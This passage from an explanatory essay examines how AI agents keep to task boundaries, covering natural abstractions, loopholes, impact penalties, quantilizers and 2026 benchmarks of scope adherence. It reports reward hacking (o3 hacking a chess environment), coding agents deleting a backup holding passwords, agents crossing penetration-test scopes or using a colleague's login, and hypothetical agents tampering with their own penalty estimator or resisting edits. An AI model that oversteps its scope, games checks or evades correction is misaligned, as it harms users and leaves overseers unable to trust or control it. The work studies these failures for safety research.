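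Where networks do agree, the cause may be their training data. Another commenter notes that a system trained to predict English captions has to understand pictures in terms of English concepts. This helps with a language-model agent, which will probably share the manager's idea of a field whether or not that idea is natural. But agreement between such networks is weaker evidence that a controller trained only on data from valves and moisture probes would share it. Measured agreement also depends on how freely researchers may map one network onto another, since a flexible enough map can find a human concept in a network with random weights.

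On this evidence, concepts probably overlap to some extent but not exactly. One commenter separates a "useful" version of the hypothesis, in which good summaries exist, from a "unique" version, in which only one set of good summaries exists. A boundary can work with something in between, as long as the agent's model contains the few concepts that the boundary uses and somebody can check that it does.

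### Fields, membranes and property lines

Physical things and quantities are the best candidates for natural latents. An observer can read the same reservoir level at either bank, tell from either end of a field whether it has flooded, and see from either side of a vase whether it is whole.

Living things seem to have boundaries of their own. A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system independent of the outside. A cell's membrane is the usual example. In 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining the boundaries of living things and organisations as Markov blankets over time, with an active part through which the inside affects the world and a passive part through which the world affects the inside. An agent respects such a boundary if it influences the inside only through the passive part. Under this definition, an agent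 would be allowed to send a greenhouse manager letters but not to drug her tea.

However, a Markov blanket is generally not a natural latent. It satisfies mediation, but redundancy would require being able to work out the whole state of the membrane from the inside of the cell alone, and also from the outside alone. The guarantee of translation therefore doesn't cover blankets, and two models could draw different blankets around the same cell. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) makes the related criticism that a Markov blanket belongs to a model with particular variables, and that treating it as a physical edge in the world takes further assumptions. A blanket also doesn't protect the manager from persuasion, since a slanted report reaches her through her eyes, where influence is supposed to enter.

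Conventions are the hardest case. Nothing in the soil marks the property line between the greenhouse and the neighbour's field, and moisture probes on both sides could agree perfectly without revealing it. But deeds and maps record the line, and it affects where the neighbour ploughs and what he will sue over. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that a concept can become natural when influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict things far away, and Wentworth agrees. The property line may therefore be a natural latent over the behaviour of people and courts, but an agent that observes only soil has no reason to learn it.

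Such concepts change when people's purposes change. Another commenter recalls that American law once gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, the law changed so that owners couldn't forbid flights over their land. A model that had learned the old concept perfectly would then have drawn the wrong boundary. One commenter also doubts that "justice" is as natural a concept as "tree", because justice depends on people's social instincts and the accidents of evolution.

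Some conventions are hardly redundant at all. Suppose a client hires an agent to test the security of twelve computers and lists them in a contract. A thirteenth machine on the same network may look exactly the same, and if the contract is the only record, the agent can't tell from the traffic that this machine is off limits. But an explicit list hardly needs a natural concept, because the designer can give it to the agent, and an address is either on it or not. The property line is similar once somebody has surveyed it. "Don't harm the neighbour's crops" is the opposite case, because a good model will probably contain the concept but nobody has drawn its exact boundary.

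### A list of anchors is still a list

Even if each thing outside the task were a natural abstraction, the collection of them might not be one. The greenhouse manager cares about the reservoir, the field, the town's power supply and her own instructions. These have little in common except that she doesn't want the agent to interfere with them.

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, argues that an abstraction is good only relative to the questions one uses it to answer. He measures how much an abstraction leaks by comparing the right answers with those one would give knowing only the abstraction and assuming as little as possible about everything else. Someone who knows only the reservoir's average level can answer nearly every question about water supply but none about the fish. Millidge also expects some abstractions to serve many questions, which is close to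 Wentworth's view. That expectation supports taking the individual concepts from the agent's model, but the manager still has to say which questions matter to her.

A natural latent is also a single variable for a whole set of observables, so it captures only what they all share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate variable for each group of observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two pairs. A good condensation has variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each pair, and the shape that all the clusters share. In a valley with four fields, where each pair of fields shares a drain, a condensation could have one variable for the weather, one for each drain and one for each field. A natural latent over all four fields would capture the weather, but not the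 drains or the individual fields.

The *Summary* shows that natural latents are a special case of condensation. When two models have perfect condensations of the same observables, they agree on each variable taken together with the variables that cover larger groups of observables. So the agent's variable for the neighbour's field might also include information about the drain and the weather, and a rule about the field would have to allow for that.

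### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem requires both models to give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, and its error terms don't cover disagreement about them. A manager usually employs an agent because it predicts better than she does. She can avoid some of the problem by choosing observables that both predict well, such as the readings of two moisture probes, since the theorem allows the models to disagree about everything else. But she has to choose those observables first, and *Condensation and Relevance* notes that both natural latents and condensation start by assuming that the agents already share a few variables.

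That choice can decide whether there is any redundant information. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. We could also describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre reveals the side, so the redundancy disappears, although both descriptions contain the same information and physicists use both.

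Several concepts may also fit equally well. Jenner and colleagues point out that if a gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, so is any weighted sum of them, and no theorem yet shows that minds will prefer the separate quantities. Soil's electrical conductivity, for example, rises with both water and salt. An agent whose model tracks conductivity may pass many tests for tracking water, but if the limit is set on conductivity, the agent could dry the field and stay within the limit by adding salt. Varied data would help, because a learner that sees wet soil with little salt and dry soil with a lot of salt has a reason to separate water from salt. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) similarly argues that comparing diverse observations lets a learner recover the true concepts behind its data.

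Even a correct translation may be useless in practice, because the theorem doesn't account for the work needed to extract the information. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Similarly, the agent's variable could determine whether the field is wet without giving us a practical way to find out. An agent whose latent variable is the full state of the north half of the greenhouse satisfies the theorem, but has nothing that a person would recognise as a temperature.

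A more serious objection for a boundary seems to be that natural latents depend on how the world usually behaves, and an agent can change that. The greenhouse's air temperature is a natural latent while the fan is running. If the agent turns off the fan and heats only the north half, that half may reach 30 °C while the south stays at 10 °C. You can no longer infer one half's temperature from the other's, and "the temperature" of the greenhouse no longer refers to one thing. The manager and the agent may have agreed about every ordinary day and still disagree about whether an average of 20 °C satisfies her rule. So the shared concept is least reliable for unusual plans, which most need checking.

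A concept that two models share can also have an unclear edge. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 13 and 23 °C, and the concept is "warmer than 18 °C", judged from the average of 100 thermometers in either half. The two halves almost always agree, and the calculation that gave 0.058 bits for the coin gives 0.037 here. The uncertainty comes from temperatures within a few tenths of a degree of 18. But an agent that wants to save fuel has a reason to keep the greenhouse as close to 18 °C as the rule allows. At exactly 18 °C, each half's average is equally likely to be above or below the limit, whatever the other half shows, and the uncertainty rises to a full bit. The manager and the agent still share the concept of temperature, but they may now disagree about whether the agent is keeping the rule.

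## Loopholes at the edge of the domain

A loophole is a plan that satisfies the stated boundary but breaks the intended one. An agent can find one without looking for it. If it saves fuel by holding the greenhouse at exactly 18 °C, the manager's limit, any error in that limit affects its plan. Loopholes, like the errors of a coarse model, matter more when the agent compares many plans.

### Why more search finds more loopholes

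Suppose the greenhouse agent has found the best plan inside its task domain, which is worth 1. Plans outside the domain, such as diverting the neighbour's water, are worth anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely. A boundary test rejects 99.9 per cent of the outside plans and passes the rest. The agent carries out the most valuable plan that passes.

An outside plan can win only if the test misses it and it is worth more than 1, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. If the agent considers n outside plans and the test's mistakes are independent, the probability that it chooses an outside plan is

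1 − (1 − 0.0009)ⁿ.

| Outside plans searched | Average number the test misses | Chance that the chosen plan is outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.99% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. With 10,000 plans, the winner is also extreme, with an average value of about 9, because it is the best of about ten that the test missed. To keep the chance of a breach below 1 per cent, the test would have to miss no more than about one outside plan in 900,000, and each tenfold increase in the number of plans searched would require a miss rate ten times lower.

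Making outside plans less valuable helps less than one might expect. Even if they were worth at most 1.1, the agent searching 10,000 of them would still choose one 60 per cent of the time. The chance falls to zero only when no outside plan beats the best inside one. Path-specific objectives are meant to ensure this for variables like the manager's instruction.

Assuming that mistakes are independent is pessimistic in one way, because similar plans tend to pass or fail together. If the 10,000 plans came in 100 families that each passed or failed as a whole, the chance of a breach would be only about 10 per cent. But a capable agent can learn what the test rejects and search for a similar plan that passes, rather than sampling plans at random.

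### Extremes and near neighbours

"Edge instantiation" is Yudkowsky's name for the tendency of the highest-scoring plan to be a weird extreme of what people had in mind. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives the classic example, Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that the plan with the most smiles would fill space with microscopic smiley faces, since more small faces fit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. If the greenhouse manager caps nitrate in the runoff but forgets phosphate, the most profitable plan may bring nitrate right up to the cap and use as much phosphate as is profitable.

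Simple repairs often move the extreme somewhere else. Arbital imagines an agent that floods a workplace because its task is to fill a cauldron:

- Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It moves less than that to build helpers, and they flood the workplace.
- The designers give a score of 1 for four buckets of water and 0 for less, so that extra water earns nothing. The agent can still raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by having helpers refill it repeatedly.
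- The designers tell the agent to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workplace also meets this standard, so some other part of the agent may settle the choice, such as a routine that prefers plans that take up less disk space.

The penalty itself can become extreme. Arbital describes a proposed impact penalty of the form X/Y, where Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. A one in a billion chance of a penalty of 10¹² subtracts 1,000 from the agent's expected score, far more than a task score between 0 and 1 can add. The agent would then spend all its effort making tiny risks even smaller.

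Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens after a designer forbids one bad plan. If the goal ranked that plan highest, the next best is often the most similar plan that the prohibition misses. In the article's example, an AI meant to make people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise every drug the AI administers, and it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and later to advertise it. After the last patch, the AI behaves well until it is capable enough to prevent further edits and thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

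The pattern arises only when the agent searches for ways to reach a goal, there are too many options to check, and the designers can't define exactly what they want. If a noughts and crosses program must not play in the centre, people can check that none of the other eight squares does the same job. They can do the same for a valve with ten settings, but not for an agent that can combine thousands of commands.

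Christiano agreed with most of this in a comment on the article, but he thought that maximising a goal while excluding bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty was so obviously doomed that sensible people wouldn't build such systems. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would choose the maximum of anything over a large set of options, which Yudkowsky expected and Christiano did not. Christiano's objection to ad hoc penalties bears on U = u − μR. If R really captures impact, the penalty is not ad hoc, but every exception and special variable that designers add to R makes it more like the list of forbidden drugs.

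### What loopholes exploit

Some loopholes use effects that the definition doesn't count. Suppose the manager limits the water in the two ditches on her neighbour's field, because runoff has always gone into them. The agent can meet the limit by sending the water through a buried drain into the same field.

A definition may also attribute the agent's effects to somebody else. The 50-kilogram limit counts only what the agent itself moves. Armstrong describes a similar gap in attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve various goals. In *Appendix*, a post on helper agents, he argues that in many circumstances an agent can build a helper without triggering the penalty, and the helper can then become very powerful. The penalty measures the agent's own abilities, so it may not count power that the helper keeps for itself.

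Armstrong was also the first to notice what Arbital calls the problem of the backup AGI, where the baseline hides the agent's effect. Suppose two AIs are draining a reservoir, and either will finish the job alone if the other stops. Each AI compares working with doing nothing, finds that the reservoir ends up empty in both cases, and counts its own impact as zero, even though the reservoir would lose no water if neither worked. An agent could create this situation itself by building a backup during one task so that its impact in the next appears to be zero. But requiring the agent to count the backup's later effects during the first task gives it a reason to reduce its impact across tasks, for instance by influencing its programmers to assign it smaller ones.

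The designers could instead have each AI calculate its impact as if the other were off, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's design with the laser. Each would then count the whole reservoir as part of its impact. This covers only the backups the designers know about, and not, say, a contractor who would have drained the reservoir anyway.

Many small effects can also add up to a large one. A rule that ignores any spill under one litre permits 1,000 actions that each spill 0.9 litres, or 900 litres in all. Penalising the square of each step's effect has the same weakness, because spilling ten litres in one step gives a penalty of 100, while spilling one litre in each of ten steps gives a total penalty of 10.

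Copies of an agent can do the same. If 10,000 greenhouse agents each take 500 litres from a reservoir of five million, each lowers it by 0.01 per cent and together they empty it. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could have a large joint impact, and suggest making each AI indifferent to the others. That would keep the AIs from relying on one another's contributions, but it would not save the reservoir, because each agent's share is small whatever it assumes about the rest. Metering all the agents together under a shared limit would save it.

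An agent may also change the boundary itself, for instance by altering the model that produces its estimate of R. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if the program identifies the agent's probability estimator as "the output of that box over there", the agent can reduce its penalty by altering the box. They aren't fully reassured by the argument that an agent committed to low impact would want to keep its estimator accurate, since a sloppy definition could let the agent change R by changing how it prepares the estimator's data.

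The programmers who set the boundary can also create loopholes. If they can exempt certain consequences from an agent's penalty, the agent may prefer plans whose harmful consequences they would exempt by mistake. Such plans lower the penalty without changing the agent's sensors or code.

### Models that exploit flawed tests

Most experiments on loopholes concern tests of success rather than boundaries. The two are similar because an agent can satisfy either kind of rule without doing what people meant. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting gaps in how the score is calculated.

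Such gaps are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) used an automated tool, BenchJack, to audit ten benchmarks (sets of tasks with automatic scoring). Simple exploits worked on nearly all the tasks in nine of them, including the widely used programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Most of the causes were flaws in a benchmark's overall design that exposed almost every task at once. This suggests that a miss rate of 0.1 per cent is optimistic for rules that nobody has tried hard to break. The audit doesn't show how often models use the exploits on their own.

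*Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in computer-security exercises, collects some results from other experiments. Palisade Research had models play chess against a stronger opponent, and OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88 per cent of runs. The chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after explicit nudging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30 per cent on research engineering tasks. The models also showed awareness that users would not want this behaviour, so misunderstanding the task can't be the whole explanation.

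These rates measure different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, warns against pooling such rates into one. It recommends reporting whether a model could inspect the scoring code and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison. It tested 13 models on tasks that required tools and found exploit rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, from the same family but without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. The difference fits the idea that training a model hard on a score teaches it to find gaps in the score, but *EvalSafetyGap* calls the comparison only suggestive because it covers a single family. R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 also tried to change a task's constraints to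 succeed, especially on harder versions, which is the same kind of loophole as tampering with a boundary.

The two Claude models completed 86 and 89 per cent of the tasks without a recorded exploit. The search calculation assumes that the agent carries out any profitable plan that passes the test, but a capable model may leave a loophole unused if its training has taught it to follow the intention behind the rule.

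It is hard to tell in advance whether a model will exploit loopholes in a new setting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes of four types in 21 text games to check automatically whether a model used them. A model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Hacking rates also varied widely between planted bugs of the same type, partly because some were easier to find. A model that exploits nothing in testing may therefore have done so only because the tests contained no loophole it could find.

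Closing gaps helps. According to *Every Model Cheats*, hardening the environments in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reduced exploits by 87.7 per cent, or about seven in every eight. In the search calculation, a test with an eighth as many gaps gives the same protection against eight times as many plans. But an agent that searches a hundred times as many plans would more than cancel that gain.

### Lists of what is allowed

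Unlike a list of forbidden things, a list of allowed things rules out whatever its writer didn't think of. Arbital gives the main reason to prefer an allowed list, which is that an agent may later gain the ability to affect new things. Suppose an update gives the greenhouse agent a command that controls the neighbour's sprinklers. The agent could use it immediately if the manager had listed only forbidden commands, but it would have to ask her first if she had listed the allowed ones.

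An allowed list controls the individual steps of a plan better than their combinations. Twenty allowed commands make 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, different sequences of ten steps, and nobody can inspect them all for harmful combinations, such as running the pump with the drain open. The list also hardly restricts the agent if one of the 20 commands is as broad as "run a program", however narrow the other 19 are.

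### Conservative concepts

A designer can give the agent examples of acceptable plans, instead of a list of individual commands, and have it stay close to them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a concept that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also admits 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and admits much less, and "primes between 3 and 19" admits less still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but an agent that followed it could never do anything new. A conservative concept is a simple rule that admits as little as possible beyond the examples.

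The article applies this to an AI that must make a burrito that is safe to eat. Negative examples containing botulinum may teach it to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and adding examples with ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative concept lets the designers rely on the good burritos, none of which contained poison. The concept has to cover the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. A conservative plan also uses familiar methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them, instead of assembling a burrito with nanomachines.

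A commenter asked whether this was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Yudkowsky replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. This seems right, because a penalty on false positives can act only on the negative examples in the training data. If none of those examples contained ricin, a heavier penalty wouldn't teach the AI about it.

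For a greenhouse agent, conservatism would exclude the buried drain if all the approved plans used the ditches. In the search calculation, suppose it also rejects 99 of every 100 outside plans that the boundary test misses. The chance of a breach among 10,000 outside plans then drops from over 99.9 per cent to about 9 per cent. Among a million, it is back above 99.9 per cent, so conservatism only delays the problem until the search is larger, unless its errors are extremely rare. Arbital makes the same point that, under enough pressure, an agent may find a dangerous plan that counts as conservative. A greenhouse agent that only repeats familiar plans will also not discover a better way to water.

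### Asking about large effects

The agent can refer unfamiliar steps and large effects to its operators instead of rejecting them. A person may then recognise a danger that no rule describes. But this depends on how the size of an effect is measured, so it misses effects that are individually small or that the definition attributes to someone else.

Repeated requests are a further weakness, because the agent can keep searching for a harmful plan that the manager will approve. Suppose she mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 100. If the agent revises each rejected plan and asks again, the chance that she has approved a harmful one after 100 independent requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. She can reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests and by treating a refusal as covering similar plans, though she then has to decide what counts as similar.

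### Quantilizers

All these remedies make the test stricter, but the agent still searches for the best plan that passes. Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), summarises the idea. The method starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a competent person might choose, weighted by how likely that person would be to choose them. A q-quantilizer ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1 per cent.

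Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Here D(a) is the probability that the base distribution gives to plan a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. If the base policy breaks the boundary with probability p, summing over all the plans that break it shows that the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q. If p is 10⁻⁵ and q is 0.01, the bound is 10⁻³. The quantilizer reaches this bound when all the plans that break the boundary are profitable enough to be in the top 1 per cent, where they make up 10⁻⁵/0.01 of the probability.

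In the table below, p is 10⁻⁵ and the values of the base policy's plans are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| q | Average value of the chosen plan | Highest possible chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999995 | 1 (no guarantee) |

As q falls, most of the gain in value comes early, while the risk keeps growing. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer resembles an agent that asks the base policy for 100 plans and carries out the best one. The probability that at least one of them breaks the boundary is also at most 100p. The guarantee therefore amounts to a limit on how many plans the agent compares, though it matters that the plans come from a careful base policy.

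The bound holds for the intended boundary without a boundary test, and it covers loopholes nobody has thought of, as long as the base policy rarely uses them. Likewise, if the base policy almost never hands its job to a powerful maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so, whereas an agent that accepts any good-enough plan might.

Carey contrasts this with agents that maximise a weighted sum of the score and a bonus for resembling people. Such an agent still chooses a single plan. If the base distribution is spread over a vast number of plans, each has almost no probability under it, so D does not limit how bad the chosen plan could be.

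When harms differ in size, the guarantee needs a further condition. Suppose the score omits some considerations, and the base policy's expected loss from them is at most k. If these considerations can only make a plan worse, the quantilizer's expected loss from them is at most k/q. But if they can also make plans better, a few hugely beneficial plans may offset many harmful ones in the base policy's average, and the quantilizer might pick only the harmful ones. Carey proves that without a limit on hidden benefits or losses, only pure imitation has a guarantee. This problem doesn't arise for a boundary that each plan either breaks or keeps, because plans that keep it can't cancel out plans that break it.

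Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car between two hills earned its score for being far to the right, although its real task was to reach the finish line. In another, a one-legged robot earned its score for leaning forward, although it was supposed to hop. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation, and on the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. These quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations and only approximated the ideal one, so the experiments test the practical method more than the theorem.

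Long tasks weaken the guarantee, and MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of steps can become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as under the base policy. This brings back the loophole of many small steps. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this within each plan, but risk still accumulates across plans. An agent that carries out 1,000 independent plans, each with a breach probability of 10⁻³, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach.

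The guarantee is also only as reliable as the estimate of p. To be 95 per cent confident that a base policy breaks the boundary less than once in 100,000 runs, testers would need about 300,000 runs in a row without a breach, and would have to recognise any breach that occurred.

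## How well language-model agents keep to a stated or implied scope

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a typical language-model agent of 2026 has no formula, list or test to check its plans against. A language model writes its commands and software called a framework carries them out, but neither calculates an impact penalty. The boundary of the agent's task is whatever the user's request states or a sensible person would infer from it.

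A request such as "Handle my travel", an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), doesn't settle how much the agent may spend, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the user's identity documents. The agent has to fill some of these gaps to do the job. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents that operate phones, tries to distinguish filling a gap from exceeding the request. An agent adding an event to a calendar may take the event's address from a booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, following it would disclose something the user never agreed to share. Similarly, "do what Ella tells you" doesn't by itself authorise a payment to Ella.

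Researchers can measure scope adherence, the share of runs in which the agent never acts outside the scope. Learning what boundary the model represents is harder. An agent may act outside the scope because it read the scope more broadly than the user meant, because it didn't know what its command would affect, or because it understood both and acted anyway. A run that stays in scope is also ambiguous, since a weak agent may never reach the boundary.

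### With and without a written scope

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks that were easy to overdo. In one, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files: two project files, two junk files, and an old backup that holds the only copy of some live passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

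They call an action overeager if the request doesn't explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it either changes something or reads from a place they marked as sensitive. Each scenario has fixed rules, or traps, such as "the backup is gone", and a run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one. They included a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without triggering a trap and a scripted careful agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one.

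One study tested the effect of a written scope by running two versions of each of 76 scenarios in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with three models. The versions were identical except that one included a paragraph on what the user consented to.

| Model inside Claude Code | Overeager runs with the paragraph | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
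| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that spells out the scope tests whether agents can match text, not whether they can infer a boundary. But the experiment can't distinguish matching the paragraph stating the scope from understanding it, and either would satisfy the user. It does show that without that paragraph, the agents often failed to keep to the boundary the researchers intended.

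The size of the effect is uncertain. The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot. The gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when four other features of the scenarios were varied as well. Without the paragraph, MiniMax-M2.7 had a rate of 21.1 per cent in the pilot but 6.6 per cent when the pilot was repeated with another random seed.

### The same model in different frameworks

The full benchmark, OverEager-Bench, has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four frameworks and six models. On the three models that all four frameworks shared, the rate of overeager actions was 0.2 to 4.5 per cent for OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for the more permissive Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

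A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite of the earlier result, which seemed to strongly support asking first. It tested the same four frameworks with five models, using 500 runs for each of the 20 framework-model pairs. The reversal appears in the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both studies used.

| Framework running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Bench | SNARE |
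|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

SNARE differs in several ways. It covers 24 types of overstepping and five consent conditions, from silence to an explicit refusal. After a minimum number of runs for each type, it uses the remaining runs on the combinations that have produced the most overstepping so far. It also adds small pressures to the scenarios. It counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves behind or removes any file when the task didn't call for it, even if the user wouldn't mind.

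That last rule is a small impact measure, which the researchers apply after the run, using the starting state as the baseline. Like the planners that counted changed facts, it counts harmless changes, so a framework that leaves its working files behind would score badly. This may explain some of the reversal, but the study didn't test the scoring rule separately from the other differences.

Across SNARE's 10,000 runs, 19.5 per cent were overeager, and the rates for individual framework-model pairs ranged from 4.8 to 57.2 per cent. Qu and colleagues call these elicitation rates, which measure how often the method can provoke overstepping, not how often it happens in ordinary use. The choice of framework accounted for 56 per cent of the explained variation between pairs, the choice of model for 21 per cent, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 23 per cent. Of the 953 scenarios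 that the researchers tried on at least three pairs, only 26 provoked overstepping in at least 80 per cent of those pairs.

So one model's rate in one framework is weak evidence of the boundary the model itself represents. The framework's instructions and tools might change what the model infers, or the framework might stop the model from acting on a bad inference. Neither benchmark distinguishes between these explanations.

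A human check of the scoring on 50 OverEager-Bench runs found no missed cases, but about a quarter of the flagged cases were false alarms. All of these came from one type of scenario, whose rule could fire on an empty record. That type was among the most common in the permissive frameworks, so the rates for those frameworks are probably somewhat too high.

### Tasks that agents can finish only by leaving the scope

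OverEager-Bench always gives the agent an acceptable way to finish, but *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives it none. The 30 ScopeBench tasks are simulated penetration tests, in which a client authorises someone to look for security weaknesses in its systems. In each task, the agent is told to recover a secret code that it can reach only by going outside the stated scope.

In one task, the agent has an ordinary helpdesk account and must check whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The scope forbids changing a ticket's owner, but the account can read this ticket only after such a change. The agent should try to read the ticket and stop when that fails.

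Each of eight models attempted every task three times without a scope and six times with one. The attempts without a scope measure capability.

| Model | Solved the task with no scope | Stayed in scope | Stayed in scope, corrected for judging errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 42.8% | 47.3% |
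| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% | 83.5% |

The two weakest models stayed in scope most often, perhaps partly because they seldom got far enough to leave it. But weakness can't explain why Opus 4.8 stayed in scope twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, since Opus also solved more tasks.

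An agent that submits the code in a run with a scope must have crossed the boundary. This happened in 227 of the 1,440 runs. A separate language model judged the rest and found 331 more crossings. An expert who didn't know the judge's verdicts reviewed 100 of the runs it judged, confirming 36 of the 50 it had flagged and finding no crossing in the 50 it had cleared. The judge therefore overcounts crossings, and the last column of the table corrects for this.

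In 46 of the 331 cases, the agent obtained the code by a forbidden action and never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the agent recognises that it has left the scope, then looks for a permitted route until it runs out of turns. In this pattern, the agent applies the boundary to its action only after taking it.

Caldwell and colleagues call their violation rates of 13 to 66 per cent an upper bound. No ScopeBench task can be finished within the scope, whereas most ordinary jobs can. As in the search for loopholes, an agent chooses a forbidden plan only if it scores higher than the best permitted one, so violations should be less common when a permitted plan can succeed.

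The argument is reasonable but untested, because no ScopeBench task has a permitted solution to compare with. An agent whose permitted route is slow or hard to find might be under nearly as much pressure to overstep. The bound also applies only to stated scopes. In OverEager-Bench, agents overstepped even though they could have finished the task within scope, and they did so more often when the scope was unstated. The ScopeBench tasks also look like a well-known type of hacking exercise, so a model may suspect that it is being tested. Caldwell and colleagues don't know whether that would make it more careful or less.

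The researchers also tried each scope in two wordings, a casual message and a formal brief with numbered rules. Averaged across models, the violation rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Opus 4.8 violated the scope 11 percentage points more often with the casual version, but other models moved in the opposite direction, and 30 tasks are too few to settle the effect on any one model. The researchers conclude that formal wording is not a reliable way to enforce a scope.

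Even careful people disagree about where a clearly worded boundary lies. When five experts labelled 100 runs from the same family of tasks, they all agreed on only 68.

### Continuing real work sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to design a test that agents wouldn't recognise as a test. They took 100 real programming sessions from a public collection and cut each off at a natural point. A second language model then played both the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges, steering the session towards a situation in which the agent might overstep. Testing three models in three situations per session gave 900 audits.

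The audits seem to have been realistic. When another model was asked to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, it chose the audits about as often as the real sessions they continued. The agents said they suspected a test in only 5 of the 900 audits, and they were never certain.

Most of the behaviour was mild. The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a 1-to-10 scale of how far an agent exceeded its mandate, and about seven in ten audits scored 1. But how often agents overstepped depended strongly on the situation.

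| Situation | What counts as overstepping | Share of audits, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own login fails and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6% |
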